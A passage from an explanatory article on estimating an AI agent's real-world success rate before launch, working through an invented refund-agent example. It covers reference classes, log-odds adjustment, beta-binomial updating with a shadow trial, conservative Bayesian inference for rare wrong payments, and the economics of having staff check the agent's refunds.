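It's less clear how much of this gain came from using reference classes. In the fourth year, forecasts that people explained with a reference class scored best, but those questions may have been easier because similar past cases were available. In the first year, a different course, on questioning assumptions and imagining best and worst cases, worked just as well. In some years, training also led people to update their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of the gain. An agent's team has fewer chances to update before launch. The volunteers also weren't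 predicting the success of their own work, so an hour of training might do less for developers who want their agent to succeed.

### Keeping score

In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how the winning group in the same tournament beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by putting its most accurate forecasters together in elite teams. It could identify them only because it had scored everyone's forecasts. In *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) recommend a similar approach to companies but warn that it exposes how unreliable their predictions and forecasters are.

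Developers should write down their forecast before launch, with the date and the version of the agent it applies to. Without a record, a team that forecast 94% and got 85% may remember expecting something in the high eighties. OpenAI registers its predictions for new models for similar reasons.

The retailer's five earlier forecasts were 8 points too high on average, but with so few launches the true bias could plausibly be from almost nothing to 16 points. This is some evidence of optimism, but not enough for the company to know how much to subtract. It would need many more launches to tell which of its engineers forecast best.

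Scoring works only if people gain more from an accurate forecast than from influencing the decision it informs. Suppose a company pays an engineer a bonus of $1,000, minus $1,000 times their Brier score. An engineer who expects 85% success but forecasts 94% would expect to lose about $8 on average compared with forecasting 85%. The engineer still benefits from exaggerating if the higher forecast gets the agent approved and approval is worth more than $8 to them.

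If companies punish anyone whose agent misses its forecast, engineers will forecast lower reliability than they expect. A team can also improve its score by sending difficult requests to staff or by changing what counts as a failure. And if managers cancel every agent with a low forecast, the records will contain only the higher forecasts.

Matsubara's thesis on software estimation describes practitioners who lack the skills to defend their estimates and deliberately change them under pressure from business goals. A company could reduce that pressure by collecting private forecasts and opening them only when the results are in, so that whoever approves the launch can't see them. The approver would have to rely on other evidence, but the company would later have an honest record of what people expected.

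### Lower forecasts or better distinctions

| Method | Effect on the average forecast | Effect on telling good cases from bad |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks for bugs | 12 to 15 points lower | Possibly better for two of three models |
| Statistical correction | Removes the average error if new cases resemble old ones | None |
| Agent learns of its failures | Lower for some models | Little change |
| Outsiders without a reference class | May also be too high | Poor for personal goals |
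| Premortem | Lower confidence, at least at first | Finds specific faults to test |
| Listing failures separately | Lower in some studies, unchanged or higher in others | Unclear |
| Base-rate training | Less overconfidence | Somewhat better |
| Scored records | Show how large the bias is | Show who forecasts well, after many launches |

Suppose a company will launch any of its five agents that it expects to succeed on more than 85% of requests. Two would succeed on 92% and 90%, and the other three on 75%, but the developers forecast 93% for all five. Subtracting 12 points from each forecast to correct for optimism gives 81%, which is almost exactly the true average, but the company would then reject all five agents, including the two that exceed the threshold. If a premortem led the developers to run a test that the three weak agents failed, the company could launch the other two.

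## How is a failure rate estimated before launch, step by step?

The refund team can use the records of similar earlier agents to measure how far their success rates fell between testing and launch. It then applies that drop to its own agent's test score and adjusts the result to fit a small trial. All the figures for the refund agent and the earlier agents are invented.

### Failures and the forecast

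The team first writes down what counts as a failure. A request fails if the customer doesn't get a refund they are owed, gets one they aren't owed, or gets one without an identity check. A payment to the wrong account is a serious failure. The forecast covers every request in the agent's first month.

The team counts serious failures separately, because records that mix types of failure can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

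The engineers then record their forecast of 94% success before anyone shows them the earlier cases. If they saw those cases first, they might lower the forecast, and the company couldn't later tell how optimistic they had been.

### Ten earlier agents

Suppose other firms share the test scores and first-month success rates for ten customer-service agents, and the team has decided that these agents are a suitable reference class.

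| Agent | Test score | Field success rate | Fall in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 68% | 16 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 67% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 91% | 79% | 12 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 92% | 90% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 94% | 64% | 30 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 96% | 81% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 97% | 94% | 3 | 0.7 |

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these drops. Agent 3's success rate fell six points, which raised its failure rate by half, from 12% to 18%. Agent 10's success rate fell only three points, but its failure rate doubled, from 3% to 6%. Adjusting by points can also give impossible rates. If an earlier agent had done eight points better in the field than in testing, the same change would take the refund agent from 94% to 102%. Multiplying failure rates has a similar problem, because tripling a 40%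 rate gives 120%.

Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 94% success rate has odds of 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7 to 1, and log-odds of 2.75. Subtracting 1.1 from the log-odds divides the odds by about three, whatever the starting score, and the result always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%.

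Some evidence for this scale comes from image-recognition models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared models' accuracy on old and new versions of two well-known tests. A straight line explained about 98% of the variation in raw accuracy and more than 99.5% of the variation in log-odds. However, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that some changes in the data produced a precise line, while others produced one for only some models, or none. Even where there is a line, the drop may be larger for high-scoring models, so the team should plot its own cases to check. In the table, the drop is only weakly related to the test score, so applying the same drop to every agent is reasonable.

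The median drop is 1.1, and the standard deviation is 0.6. The team subtracts the median from the refund agent's log-odds and converts the result back to a success rate:

2.75 − 1.1 = 1.65

1 / (1 + e^−1.65) = 84%

If drops are roughly normally distributed, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. That puts the log-odds between 0.88 and 2.42, and the success rate between about 71% and 92%. The engineers' 94% is above this range.

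### Turning the range into imaginary requests

To combine this range with trial results, the team can express it as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Two numbers set the curve's shape and act as counts of imaginary successes and failures. With 16.5 successes and 3.5 failures, the curve's 80% range is 71% to 92%, almost the same as the original range. Its average is 16.5/20, or 82.5%, slightly below the 84% median because the rate has more room to fall than to rise.

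Data from ten agents that may have handled many thousands of real requests therefore counts as only 20 imaginary requests. The data shows very precisely how well those ten agents did, but they differed so much that they are only a rough guide to an eleventh. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that adding a new system's results directly to an old system's data makes the estimate look too certain. The biggest uncertainty is often how much the change of system matters. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they use past trials to predict a new one. *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?* describes a method that includes the variation between trials in the prediction.

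### Adding a shadow trial

Suppose the team runs a shadow trial on 50 real requests, and reviewers find that the agent handled 38 of them correctly. The team adds the 38 successes to the first number and the 12 failures to the second. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the online statistics textbook *Bayes Rules!*, explains this update with an election. The candidate had about 45% support in past polls, which the chapter represents as 45 imaginary supporters and 55 opponents. In a new poll, 30 of 50 voters support the candidate, so the totals become 75 and 75 and the estimate rises to 50%.

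For the refund agent:

(16.5 + 38) / (20 + 50) = 54.5/70 = 78%

The 80% range is now about 71% to 84%. The estimate is a weighted average of the trial's 76% (weight 50/70) and the earlier agents' 82.5% (weight 20/70).

| Stage | Estimated success rate | Expected failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' forecast | 94% | 60 |
| After applying the median drop | 84% | About 160 |
| After the shadow trial | 78% | About 220 |

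The middle row uses the median. Averaged over the whole curve, the expected number of failures at that stage is 175.

The trial is strong evidence against the engineers' forecast. If the true success rate were 94%, the chance of 12 or more failures in 50 requests would be about 3 in 100,000. At 84%, the chance would be about 9%.

The same method helped Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, get approved by the FDA, the American drug regulator, in 2022. According to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the main analysis of Rebyota's final trial formally included data from an earlier trial. But both trials tested the same product, whereas the refund team is relying on data from other firms' agents.

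The 50 requests should come from 50 different customers. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three AI models read official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. Counting every run as separate evidence, they estimated that the best model failed on at most 3.6% of tasks. Counting each chemical only once raised this upper estimate to 33.5%. Both figures show only how the average estimate changes with different starting assumptions, so neither allows for luck in the choice of chemicals. The refund agent's requests could also be related if one database fault spoiled several of them, and the true range would then be wider than 71% to 84%.

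*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual margin-of-error formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. If the agent had handled all 50 requests correctly, that formula would give a success rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. The beta calculation would give 66.5/70, or 95%.

### Different cases and a larger trial

| Evidence | Estimate before the trial | Estimate after the trial | 80% range after the trial |
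|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 84% | 78% | 71% to 84% |
| Another class, with a median drop of 0.6 | 90% | 80% | 75% to 86% |
| Only three past cases | 84% | 76% | 69% to 83% |
| 380 successes in 500 trial requests | 84% | 76% | 74% to 79% |

The team might prefer to compare its agent with agents that developers had tested on recorded customer conversations. If that class had a median drop of 0.6 and the same spread, the estimate would be six points higher before the trial but only two points higher after it, so the choice of class matters much less once there are some real results.

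Three past cases with the same median and spread would give the same 84%, but the team would know much less about how large the drop might be. The standard correction for small samples widens the range before the trial to 59% to 95%, and the three cases count as about eight imaginary requests instead of 20. With ten cases, the correction widens the range only slightly, from 71% to 92% without it to 69% to 93% with it.

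A trial of 500 requests almost overrides the earlier agents, but the narrow range is only trustworthy if those requests are typical.

Past cases can also make an estimate worse. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) shows that starting from an earlier belief reduces the effect of luck but pulls the estimate in the wrong direction if that belief is badly wrong. One safeguard is to allow in advance for the chance that the past cases don't apply, as *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes for drug trials. Suppose the refund team gives this a 20% chance, and in that case treats every success rate as equally likely. With 38 successes in the trial, the estimate stays at 78%. With only 25, it would be 52% instead of 59%, because such a poor result would suggest that the earlier agents weren't comparable.

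### Correcting twice

The drop of 1.1 is the whole difference between raw test scores and field results, so it already includes the effects of harder requests, less cooperative customers and lucky test scores. The team must therefore subtract it from a raw test score, not from one already lowered for those reasons.

If the engineers had already allowed for real conditions in a forecast of 85%, subtracting 1.1 from its log-odds would count those conditions twice and give 65%, or about 350 failures per 1,000 requests. The same double counting happens if the team first adjusts its test score for the mix of requests. With 40% hard requests, the adjusted score is 83%, and subtracting the full drop from its log-odds gives 62%. To adjust for the mix, the team would have to adjust the earlier agents' scores in the same way and remeasure their drops, which would probably be smaller. To correct the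 engineers' forecasts instead, the team needs records of how far earlier forecasts, rather than test scores, were from the field results.

British transport planners avoid this mistake by adding their uplift to a base cost that excludes any adjustment for risk or optimism, according to *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*. They can reduce the uplift by dealing with a specific risk. In an example from the Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. Planners spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, so the uplift falls to £36 million. The refund team could likewise use a smaller drop if it had fixed a fault that caused many of the earlier agents' failures, but it would need evidence that the fix works.

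The team should also avoid counting the test results twice. The 84% estimate already uses the test score, and adding the test's 188 passes and 12 failures to the trial results would wrongly raise the final estimate from 78% to 90%.

Old results count for less in new conditions, even when they are a separate piece of evidence. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a self-driving car completes 1,000 runs in winter without failing. These count as about 120 runs in summer, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The refund team expects real requests to be harder than its test cases, so it has less reason than the assessor to apply its test results to deployment.

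### Wrong payments nobody has seen yet

The beta calculation works well for ordinary failures because the trial produced 12 of them, but it works badly for wrong payments if there haven't been any. Suppose the team extends the trial to 500 requests and still finds no wrong payments. If the team starts from one imaginary wrong payment and one imaginary success, the estimated rate is 1/502, or 0.2%. If it starts from 0.1 and 0.9, the estimated rate is 0.1/501, or 0.02%. The estimates differ tenfold, and the team has no good way to choose between the starting numbers.

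Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that choosing a complete starting curve adds assumptions the assessor can't justify. These assumptions may be harmless when there is plenty of data, but they can be dangerous when there are few or no failures. They propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a limited claim and uses the least favourable curve that fits it.

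Suppose evidence from similar payment software makes the team 80% confident that wrong payments happen less than once in 10,000 requests. The company requires a rate below one in 1,000. In the least favourable case that fits the team's claim, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. After n requests without a wrong payment, the team's confidence that the agent meets the requirement is at least:

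0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This confidence is 86% after 500 requests and reaches 95% after about 1,730. Without the earlier evidence, the team would need about 3,000 requests to reject a rate of one in 1,000 at the usual 95% level. The two kinds of confidence don't mean quite the same thing, but the earlier evidence clearly reduces the testing needed.

If the lowest achievable rate is one in a million, a single wrong payment in 2,000 requests reduces the guaranteed confidence to about 3%. Under the least favourable curve, a good agent would almost never make such a mistake, so one mistake suggests the agent is a bad one. A team that relies on this method should therefore be able to defend its initial 80%.

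### From an estimate to a launch decision

Whether a 78% success rate is good enough depends on what failures cost and what the company would do instead. Suppose each request the agent handles saves $3 of staff time, and each failure that reaches a customer costs $12 to fix. If the agent works unattended and fails on a share f of requests, the company gains 3 − 12f dollars per request. It breaks even at a failure rate of 25%, or 75% success. The Treasury guidance calls this break-even point a switching value.

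*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a general version of this threshold. The agent's success rate must be at least that of the alternative, plus the agent's extra running cost divided by the cost of a failure. If the retailer's staff make no mistakes and the agent costs $3 less per request, the threshold is 100% − 3/12 = 75%, as before. If the staff get only 95% of refunds right, the threshold falls to 70%.

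The company could also have staff check every refund before the agent issues it. Suppose each check costs $1.50 and catches every failure. Staff then handle the rejected requests themselves, so the company saves $3 only on the requests that pass. Its average gain is 1.5 − 3f dollars per request, where f is the failure rate.

| Actual success rate | Gain per request, unattended | Gain per request, with every refund checked |
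|---|---|---|
| 94% | $2.28 | $1.32 |
| 90% | $1.80 | $1.20 |
| 83% | About $1.00 | About $1.00 |
| 78% | $0.36 | $0.84 |
| 65% | −$1.20 | $0.45 |

Checking every refund is the better choice if the agent's success rate is below about 83%. The company would therefore launch the agent unattended if it relied on the engineers' forecast, but would check every refund if it used the final estimate. If the true success rate is 78% and the company handles 10,000 requests a month, trusting the engineers would cost it about $4,800 a month.

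Too much pessimism also costs money. Suppose the agent would succeed on 90% of requests, but the team corrects for optimism twice and forecasts 65%. If the company then pays for checks it doesn't need, it makes $6,000 a month less than it would by launching the agent unattended. If it cancels the launch because 65% seems too low, it gives up $18,000 a month.

For the same reason, postponing a launch with checks by two weeks to run a larger trial would cost about $4,000 if the agent succeeds 78% of the time. The trial might show that the agent can safely work unattended, but that would take a success rate above 83%, and the chance of that is only about 13%. Knowing the true rate would be worth roughly $300 a month, averaged over the possible rates, so the delay would take more than a year to pay for itself. The company could instead launch with checks and use their results to update the estimate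 at no extra cost.

These results depend on how many failures the checks catch. If staff miss a fifth of the failures, the gain from a checked launch at 78% falls from $0.84 to $0.44 per request, barely more than the gain without checks. The average cost of a failure also has to include rare, expensive failures. If one request in 200 led to a wrong payment that lost an additional $200, these losses would average $1 per request, more than the gain from an unattended launch at 78%.

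The cost of a check can matter as much as the failure rate. *The Checking Problem* (2026) recommends asking the seller of an AI tool whether the tool recognises its own errors and gives traceable citations, because these determine how much checking users must do. If a check cost the retailer $0.50 instead of $1.50, checking every refund would be worthwhile until the agent's success rate reached about 94%. The retailer would then make nearly the same profit from a checked launch as from an unattended one even if the engineers were right, so the engineers' optimism would do little damage.

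Checking only some requests may be better still, because refund requests don't all carry the same risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that if all actions carry the same risk and one error doesn't lead to others, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. Suppose three quarters of refund requests are routine, and the agent succeeds on 88% of those but only 48% of the hard ones, which still gives 78% overall. If the company let the agent handle routine requests unchecked and sent the hard ones to staff, it would gain an average of $1.17 per request, compared with $0.84 for checking everything.

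This works only if the company can recognise hard requests in advance. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patients' records and used the agents' stated confidence to decide which audits a clinician should review. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A company that compared only forecast failure rates would see almost no difference between the two, although GPT-5.4 would need about a third more review.
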